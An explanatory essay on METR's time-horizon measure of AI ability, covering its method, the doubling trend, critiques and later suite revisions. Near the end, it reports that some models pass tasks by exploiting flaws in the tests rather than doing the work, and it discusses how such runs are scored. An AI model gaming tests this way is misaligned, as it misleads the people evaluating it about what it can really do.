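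The method adapts item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together from a table of test results. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the AI results, so an AI model's ability comes out directly as a length of time. Each AI model's horizon also depends only on its own results, whereas in item response theory adding a new model can change the scores of the old ones. This simplification works only if human time is a good guide to how difficult tasks are for AI models.

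Human working time predicted the models' success on these tasks fairly well, with its logarithm explaining about 83% of the variation in their average success rates. Tasks of the same length still differed widely in difficulty, and models tended to do unexpectedly well on the same tasks. Success rates also dropped abruptly at about one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins, so the two sets may be less comparable than their shared axis implies.

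The horizon comes from the whole fitted curve, so it can differ from the model's results on tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the curve down. Using the whole curve makes the estimate less sensitive to a few results at one length, but also makes it depend on whether the logistic shape is right.

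The logistic curve has no theory behind it, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, treats it as a convenient form. The paper also tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but they can differ noticeably at success rates other than 50%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes under exponential decay and 12 minutes under the logistic curve.

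### The first trend line

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models released from 2019 to early 2025 on a logarithmic axis and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). In the revised paper, which adds results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the doubling time is 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the original paper, reported as about 50 minutes in the abstract and 59 minutes in the main text. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes, and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 reached about 9 minutes.

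The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long, as the worked example suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was around 15 minutes. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate greatly affected the level of the trend line but hardly changed its slope.

To calculate the confidence interval, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis 10,000 times, randomly resampling task groups, individual tasks and runs. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in which tasks METR had and how the runs turned out. It doesn't account for the possibility that progress is faster or slower in other kinds of work.

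The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR's one-hour tasks were unusually easy for AI, all the horizons near that length would be too long, which would shift the line upwards without tilting it much. An error in the level also affects forecasts less than an error in the slope. Going from o1's 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues use in this example. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

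The doubling time is also the paper's least settled result. It appeared to be three to four months among models released in 2024 alone, but there were too few of them to tell a real acceleration from noise. Later models and longer tasks have changed the estimates. In the first version of the paper, extrapolating the long-run trend gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching a one-month horizon, assuming the growth rate would not change.

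### Checks on other tasks

One reason to trust the trend is that METR found it in recent models before checking it against older ones. Rein said that the first version of the chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models. METR then analysed models from 2023 and 2024, still using only HCAST and RE-Bench. Later it created SWAA to measure models back to GPT-2, and compared the results with the recent trend extended backwards. In the first version of the paper, the horizon had doubled every 191 days since 2023 without SWAA's short tasks, compared with every 212 days over the full period with all the tasks. In the revised paper, the two figures are 172 and 207 days. The gap is still within the margin of error, but METR first wrote that the recent trend fits the earlier record well, and wrote in the revision that it may be faster.

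Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, which includes other people's estimates of how long each fix would take. The trend was again exponential but steeper, with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
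| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold on one set of tasks and sixtyfold on the other. Inaccurate time estimates probably account for part of the difference. METR had its own contractors try four fixes that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Two fixes labelled as one to four hours took two to three hours. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels, the weaker models' horizons should be longer too, and growth would be slower. Six tasks are too few to determine the size of the correction. Comparing the two sets of tasks supports exponential growth in 2024 much better than it supports any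 particular doubling time.

In a third check, contractors and three models tried a handful of issues that METR's staff had needed to resolve in one of METR's own software repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed roughly as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed about 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed in all 30 attempts. With a slope of 0.6, o1's horizon implies a success rate of 86% on a five-minute task and 32% on a 93-minute one. The contractor's time is clearly the better predictor here, but it still understates how hard the task was for the models.

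For the last of these checks, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", using 16 properties that make real work awkward, such as surroundings that change by themselves, mistakes that cannot be undone, and having no way to check an answer. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, by about 8% for each additional property. But progress was similar on the messier and cleaner halves of the scale. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

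This is reassuring only for mildly messy work. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 properties, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. The ratings are also subjective. Rein mentioned a colleague who would call none of the tasks messy, because a program can score them all and the instructions always specify what to do.

Messiness can also affect people and models in opposite ways. METR took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents and gave the files meaningless names. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The new instructions left the name out, which led o1 to search more broadly.

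### Why the measure stood out

An hour is meaningful to people who have never seen the test, and METR did not choose its length. Time also has a true zero, so a claim that the horizon has doubled does not depend on an arbitrary starting point, as it would for a score from item response theory. However, a doubling in hours of human work is not necessarily a doubling in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a later analysis of 228 tasks, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

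METR's tasks also span an unusually wide range, from one second to about 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. METR can therefore measure GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same scale, and can extend it by adding longer tasks, as long as it can find people to do them. If a benchmark contained only one-hour tasks, with a slope of 0.6, a model's score would rise from 10% to 90% as its horizon grew by 7.3 doublings. That would take a little over four years at the original rate, after which the benchmark would be close to saturation.

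Human time also allows tasks from unrelated sources to be compared on one scale. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's hope for an "omnibenchmark" that could compare almost any models on almost any tasks. In July 2025 METR tried this with nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests and computer use. The conversion makes sense only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR therefore left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28% (a slope below 0.25). On one such benchmark, which asked questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating from these scores would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, a figure that reflects the weak effect of video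 length more than the model's ability.

METR's straight line is also better evidence than one made by rescaling the axis to fit, because METR used human time from the start and a logarithmic scale is an ordinary choice for a quantity that ranges from seconds to hours. Rein said that METR had not tried every other way to rate difficulty, so a different measure might have predicted the models' results better. The slope was less certain than the choice of axis, since METR first estimated a doubling time of about four months from the 2024 models alone, then seven months after adding older models.

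## What an hour of time horizon means

By METR's definition, a model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing tasks like those in METR's suite that took METR's contractors about two hours. This does not mean that it can take over any job that a person would finish in two hours. Critics have objected to the choice of people and tasks, the 50% success rate, the use of hours to measure ability, and the gap between test tasks and real work. Most of these objections cast more doubt on the number of hours than on the trend, but a few cast doubt on both.

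### Whose hour it is

How long a task takes depends on who does it. On issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so a task that took a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The maintainers' times are more relevant to a company that wants a model to relieve its most experienced staff, while a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer can use the contractors' times. METR's choice to use contractors' times is reasonable, since a model also starts without having worked on the code, and the models' results on these issues fitted those times better.

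In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to how METR recruited and paid the people it timed. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, and many people did several tasks. Witkin considers this sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general. He also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour in a study of how long they take, because slow workers earn more.

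METR's bonuses gave people a reason to hurry, but only if they had a good chance of finishing first. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. The fastest person also received their full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that took five hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get $200 for finishing and another $400 for finishing first. An extra hour of work pays $80, so working an hour longer loses money only if it lowers the chance of finishing first by more than 20 percentage points.

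If everyone took one and a half times as long as they needed, a two-hour horizon would really be 80 minutes. Every other horizon would shrink by the same factor, so the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if longer tasks were padded by a larger factor. If METR's one-minute tasks really take a minute but its eight-hour tasks take only four hours, there are 7.9 doublings between them instead of 8.9, and the true doubling time is about 13% longer than METR's estimate. This error is small compared with the difference between METR's own estimates of four and seven months. Witkin's criticism is a good reason not to treat two hours as the time a typical engineer would need, but little reason to doubt the growth.

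### When longer tasks are not harder

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They admired METR's tasks but thought time was an arbitrary way to rate their difficulty. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time to answer a question depends on the reasoning, knowledge and tools it requires. They suggested that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of such tasks, one that takes people 30 seconds on average and one that takes 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. Songwriting has no sensible place on the scale, because Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

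Adam Scholl's *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes a similar argument with examples from science and exploration. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't mean the voyage was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring a huge number and talking a head of state out of a war are difficult in different ways, and Scholl doubts that hours can measure all these kinds of difficulty. He also doesn't see how a time horizon would describe what made Isaac Newton or James Watt unusual.

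Some commenters on Scholl's essay replied that METR had reported an empirical regularity, which doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Training loss also falls smoothly, and researchers found that useful before anyone could explain it. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems may run into different limits from people, so a measure could describe differences between models well even if it doesn't apply to Newton.

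Results from METR's task suite support these replies, because the time humans take on a task could hardly have predicted the models' success so well if the relation were as arbitrary as Marcus and Davis suggest. But a correlation on software tasks doesn't show that human time predicts success equally well in other domains, so METR compared nine existing benchmarks in July 2025.

For some benchmarks, METR had results for single tasks or for groups of tasks of different difficulty, so it could estimate both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For others it had only an overall percentage score, so it assumed its usual slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks. At that slope, a model with a 20-minute horizon should solve 77%, 50% and 23% of them respectively, an average of 50%,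 so an overall score of 50% implies a horizon of 20 minutes.

METR also adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where it knew how often people failed, it lengthened the task times to account for those failures. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, people succeeded on 72% of the tasks, so METR divided the task times by 0.72. This partly corrects a weakness of the original study, which ignored failed attempts.

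| Kind of task | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating computers and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

The same model could therefore have a horizon of nearly two hours in programming and about two minutes in using a mouse and a web browser. METR estimates that computer use is about two years behind. That is consistent with the 50-fold difference in horizon, which equals 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at four months each. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld's designers found that they caused 75% of the failures they examined.

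Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer is that the hour was measured on a particular kind of task. According to the essay, people needed a median of about 112 seconds for OSWorld's tasks and completed about 73% of them, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

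On some tasks, most clearly questions about videos, METR found no useful relation between time and success. To check whether irrelevant footage in long videos explained this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, where annotators had marked the relevant parts of each video. Questions were little or no harder when those parts were longer. METR suspects that a question about a long film often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was also not significantly related to how much a job paid.

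These results support Marcus and Davis on tasks that can get longer without requiring more steps, as in their example of word counting. In such cases, METR reports a plain percentage instead of a horizon. The relation between human time and model success can also disappear as models improve. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a horizon that made sense for the older model is doubtful for the newer one.

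No domain in the comparison showed growth clearly slower than exponential, which makes it less likely that METR's software tasks are a special case. However, many of the human times were rough estimates. METR based the times for one mathematics contest on the length of the exam, and its researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on sample questions from another benchmark. METR also warns that benchmark designers may choose topics where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

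### Half the time or four times in five

A 50% success rate is convenient for fitting a curve, but few people would hand over work to a model that fails half the time. *tdko's shortform*, by a forum user, lists METR's figures for 2025 models at two success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. For someone who needs the work to be right four times out of five, GPT-5 is therefore suited to 25-minute tasks.

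The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how reliability falls with length. He assumed that an AI agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−task length / half-life)

With a half-life of two hours, the model completes 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. It completes 80% of tasks that take 39 minutes, or 0.32 half-lives, and 99% of tasks that take a little less than two minutes. The formula treats a long task as a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result, like the ten-step problems discussed earlier. METR considers such a chain plausible where human time strongly predicts difficulty.

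METR's figures don't quite fit Ord's half-life model. A half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25. For o3, Ord's model gives 30 minutes and METR estimated 20. METR's estimates come from its logistic curve, so this compares two statistical models and doesn't test Ord's against raw results. Still, a natural explanation for the difference is that tasks of the same length are not equally risky.

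Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon on the whole set is about 2 hours 25 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 37 minutes instead of the 47 that a single half-life would give. The constant-risk assumption could therefore hold for each kind of task and still fail for the whole set. It would also fail for agents that correct their own mistakes.

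With either curve, a time horizon needs to be stated with a success rate, and the right rate depends on the consequences of a failure. If a programmer can check the result in a minute, a model with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour job may be well worth using, but if checking takes as long as doing the work, even 80% may be too low.

### Equal steps in hours or in doublings

METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If equal numbers of minutes stood for equal amounts of ability, this one release would have added more ability than all AI research up to and including Opus 4.5. The exact figures are uncertain because METR has few tasks this long, but any series that keeps doubling gives the same odd result, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

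Progress looks much less dramatic when measured by the share of METR's tasks that a model solves. That share rises by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of the model's time horizon. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, so it adds roughly 8 points.

The 6 points are about what we would expect from how METR spread its tasks. If the tasks were spaced evenly over their range of nearly 17 doublings, each doubling of the horizon would bring one seventeenth of them, or 5.9%, within the model's reach. The steady rise in the share of tasks solved and the exponential rise in hours are therefore the same results plotted on different scales, and choosing between the scales requires an argument about what hours mean.

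One such argument starts from people. A harder task tends to multiply the time a person needs, so human time grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

human time = constant × e^(difficulty − ability)

A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may need a minute for an answer that an adult recalls in a second. The same adult may need months with a textbook before solving an exam question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an hour, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. Similarly, METR's maintainers were up to 18 times as fast as the contractors, but hardly anyone would call them 18 times as good at programming. Psychologists often model the time people take on test questions without equating a ratio of times with a ratio of ability.

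If this is right, a model's horizon will grow exponentially as it masters steadily harder tasks. The exponential curve would then mostly reflect how much longer people take as tasks get harder, and the logarithm of the horizon would be the better measure of ability.

There is also a case for taking the hours at face value. METR measured the times instead of choosing a scale, and the length of task that models could handle did not have to grow by a constant factor from one model to the next. People may perceive ability on a compressed scale, as they do loudness, where a sound with ten times the energy seems only about twice as loud. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do a 12-hour job replaces more paid work at a time than one limited to five-hour jobs.

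The argument from wages is the strongest of these, but it concerns the value of the work and gives little evidence of ability. Even as a measure of value, it needs correcting, because someone using Opus 4.5 could already divide many 12-hour jobs into three parts and give the model each part. A longer horizon saves only the effort of dividing those jobs, checking the parts and joining them. It may save the full 12 hours on a job that nobody can divide sensibly.

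The claim that the horizon doubles every few months is sound on either view. But AI ability doubles at the same rate only if it is proportional to hours, which the comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 makes hard to believe.

### Test tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes five of the differences from its paper. A program can grade every task, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. No model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

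Benjamin Todd, in *The most important graph in AI right now*, answers that models improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks, so AI is on course to manage them later. If horizons for messy work were one-eighth as long as those for cleaner tasks and doubled every four months, they would be a year behind. Todd assumes that the doubling will continue long enough to close the gap. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, compares that assumption to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling at that rate until college.

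It also assumes that the gap between tests and real work stays constant. Scholl argues that it may not, because developers can train a model on any task with a known and checkable solution, so skills that are easy to test may improve faster than the rest. One coauthor replied that METR's paper had tested how far its results carry over to other tasks, but Scholl found those tests too narrow for conclusions about abilities that would change the world. METR says it doesn't know whether real tasks lag behind benchmarks by a constant factor or improve at a different rate.

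Some tasks in the suite may also be easier for models than their length suggests. According to Witkin, about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which he concludes were almost certainly in the training data. Of the 35 task families he could trace in METR's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 contained public tasks without solutions. This matters more for the trend than slow contractors do, because newer models may have memorized more. Public solutions don't prove that models memorized them, but comparing success on public and private tasks of the same length would show how much models had relied on memorization.

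Passing an automatic test is also a lower standard than doing usable work. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

Suppose that only half of the solutions that passed the tests were usable, for every task in METR's suite. A model with a two-hour horizon would then produce usable work on only a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would have no 50% horizon for usable work, since it would need a perfect test score just to reach 50%. In practice, short fixes are probably acceptable more often, and human programmers also have to revise their work after a reviewer rejects it. The review's author expects that within five years models will complete month-long tasks half the time when the work can be checked automatically, but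 stresses that real software work often lacks such a check.

In 2026, AI companies began to publish success rates for the work their own researchers give to AI agents. In November, Ramez Naam used these rates to test the METR chart in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He put the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures in the agents' tools. Horizons estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index were roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long.

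OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and its November update, published under the same main title, broadly support the low figure, but they also show how much that figure depends on the success rate. The first two rows of the table give the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, as reported in the update. The last two come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each pair of rates, with tasks placed at the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

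| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's figure, but partly by luck, because it is far below the task lengths that the two success rates cover. It hardly grew, which fits his claim that reliable performance on real tasks is improving much more slowly than forecasts predicted. But the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points on the shorter and longer tasks, but the odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter ones and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. This made the fitted curve flatter, so the two horizons grew at very different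 speeds.

Some of the 33-fold gap may arise because the two sides base their task times on different people. OpenAI sorts tasks by the estimated time a human would need. If that human is an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the estimates are closer to the times of METR's maintainers than to those of its contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long. At that ratio, a task that takes the researcher 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a tenfold difference but argues that the gap is still too large.

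However, Naam's nine hours is an extrapolation. He says the 80% horizon on METR's chart reached 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Familiarity with the code could account for most of that gap. Naam is right that nobody should expect AI to do nine-hour research jobs reliably, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from messier work.

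*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that people remain involved although some parts are becoming automated. This fits Naam's general picture but can't confirm a horizon of nine minutes, because a company's research might fail to speed up for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Naam also had Google's success rates for only one period, so his claim about slow growth depends on OpenAI's data.

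An average over all of OpenAI's tasks hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. Monitoring may resemble METR's video questions, since a person can spend four hours watching a run without making many decisions.

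According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in the work researchers chose to delegate. If they handed over more monitoring and fewer difficult programming tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The rate would understate the improvement if better agents encouraged researchers to delegate harder work.

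OpenAI also claims in its September report that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks only because the goal specifies no success rate. The goal also allows for human direction. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. METR's horizon measures what a model finishes alone, so "tasks that take days" in OpenAI's announcement and "tasks that take hours" on METR's chart describe different achievements.

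## How the set of timed tasks shapes the trend

METR has changed its tasks and calculations since the first paper. Each change altered the time horizons estimated for the same models, and one made the recent trend noticeably steeper.

### One model, three horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has had three official 50% horizons in four months.

| Version | Horizon of Opus 4.5 | 95% confidence interval |
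|---|---|---|
| First suite, November 2025 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| After the correction of March 2026 | 293 minutes | |

The first value was a record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR attributed the upper limit of more than 20 hours to noise from limited data. The suite had 170 tasks, although the article mistakenly says that the test covers only 14 samples. *How to game the METR plot* gives 14 as the number of tasks that take people one to four hours, the range that contained most leading models' horizons during 2025.

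For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. It mostly removed or changed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that a model could easily pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

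To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in the new software. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes, so the later rise to 320 came from the new tasks and from chance differences between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The differences were statistically significant for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in the old software. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons in the old and new software.

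The third value was calculated differently from the same runs. METR had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are scarce. According to METR (2026), correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A penalty on steep slopes would explain this, because it flattens the curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

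These revisions hardly matter for Opus 4.5. The difference between 289 and 320 minutes is about a seventh of a doubling, or two and a half weeks of progress at four months per doubling. All three values lie well inside every interval.

### The same models on a steeper line

A revision affects the trend much more if it moves old and new models in opposite directions, as Time Horizon 1.1 did.

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
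|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold on the first suite and 89-fold on the second. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the first suite and 131 days on the second. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the first and 89 days on the second.

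METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall but accepts that the suite measures something slightly different. The new doubling times lie within the old confidence intervals, but METR says this is less reassuring than it sounds. Those intervals describe how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old suite, though METR had updated some of them. Such a large change despite this overlap suggests that an entirely new suite could move the trend further.

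The doubling time for the full period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this doesn't independently confirm the long-run trend. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed a different harness. METR therefore kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which largely determine the early part of the line. The combined trend was also slightly less straight than before.

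### Too few hard tasks

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. METR's estimate of about 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than three doublings above the lower one, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

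METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" rather than a single value, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model passes three out of five such tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be from 15% to 95%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The number spread more widely than the warning, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes excited talk on social media about AI "taking off".

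The order of the models is more certain than their horizons, because unusually easy long tasks would benefit both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The human times are also least certain for tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 such tasks in the first suite but only 5 of the 31 in the second, and it estimated the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for one task the contributor wrote, METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

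Cheating creates a different kind of uncertainty. Some models pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, and METR has to decide how to score these runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if they count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, while another scoring choice gives 71 hours. The lowest value would mean that Sol made no progress beyond Opus 4.6, and the highest that the horizon grew more than twentyfold in a few months.

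Each way of scoring cheating is open to reasonable objections. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out assumes that the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have done, but it may well cheat more when it is stuck. METR does not consider any of the three resulting values robust, and adding more long tasks would not by itself settle how to score cheating.

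### The join at one minute

A different weakness appears in the lower part of the scale, where models' success rates drop abruptly between the short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. If HCAST tasks are harder for models than their length suggests, steady progress can look like acceleration.

Suppose models improve fast enough to double their horizon every four months within either set, but getting past the step between the sets takes an extra eight months. Going from 15 seconds to 4 minutes, across that step, takes four doublings and therefore 24 months instead of 16, or six months per doubling. Afterwards the horizon again doubles every four months, so the chart shows a speed-up even though the models improved at the same rate throughout.

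The timing is roughly right for a delay at the join to have made progress before 2024 look slower than it was. According to Lee, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 about 4 minutes, so models crossed the join around GPT-4's release in March 2023.

The short tasks can also affect the horizons of very strong models. Suppose a model passes 98% of 15-second tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 19 hours. If the model instead passes 99.5% of the short tasks and still passes 60% of the long ones, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at about 15 hours, so doing better on the short tasks shortens the model's horizon by about a fifth.

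Counting the short tasks that Opus 4.6 failed as successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, from 12 hours to 9. Failures on tasks that take a few seconds are unlikely to be useful evidence of whether a model can manage a day's work. They more likely result from an ambiguous question or a slip, and the estimate depends on them only because the suite has so few tasks near the model's limit.

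But these problems are too small to explain the recent growth. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released about a year later, doubling about every 3.3 months. Cutting the last value by 25% lengthens the doubling time to 3.8 months, still far below seven. The growth also occurred well above the join, in the range that HCAST covers. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite, and Opus 4.5, released 18 months later, reached 320 minutes, a doubling every three months. One reanalysis estimated the horizons without assuming a logistic curve, using only tasks of similar length, and found somewhat wider intervals but much the same trend.

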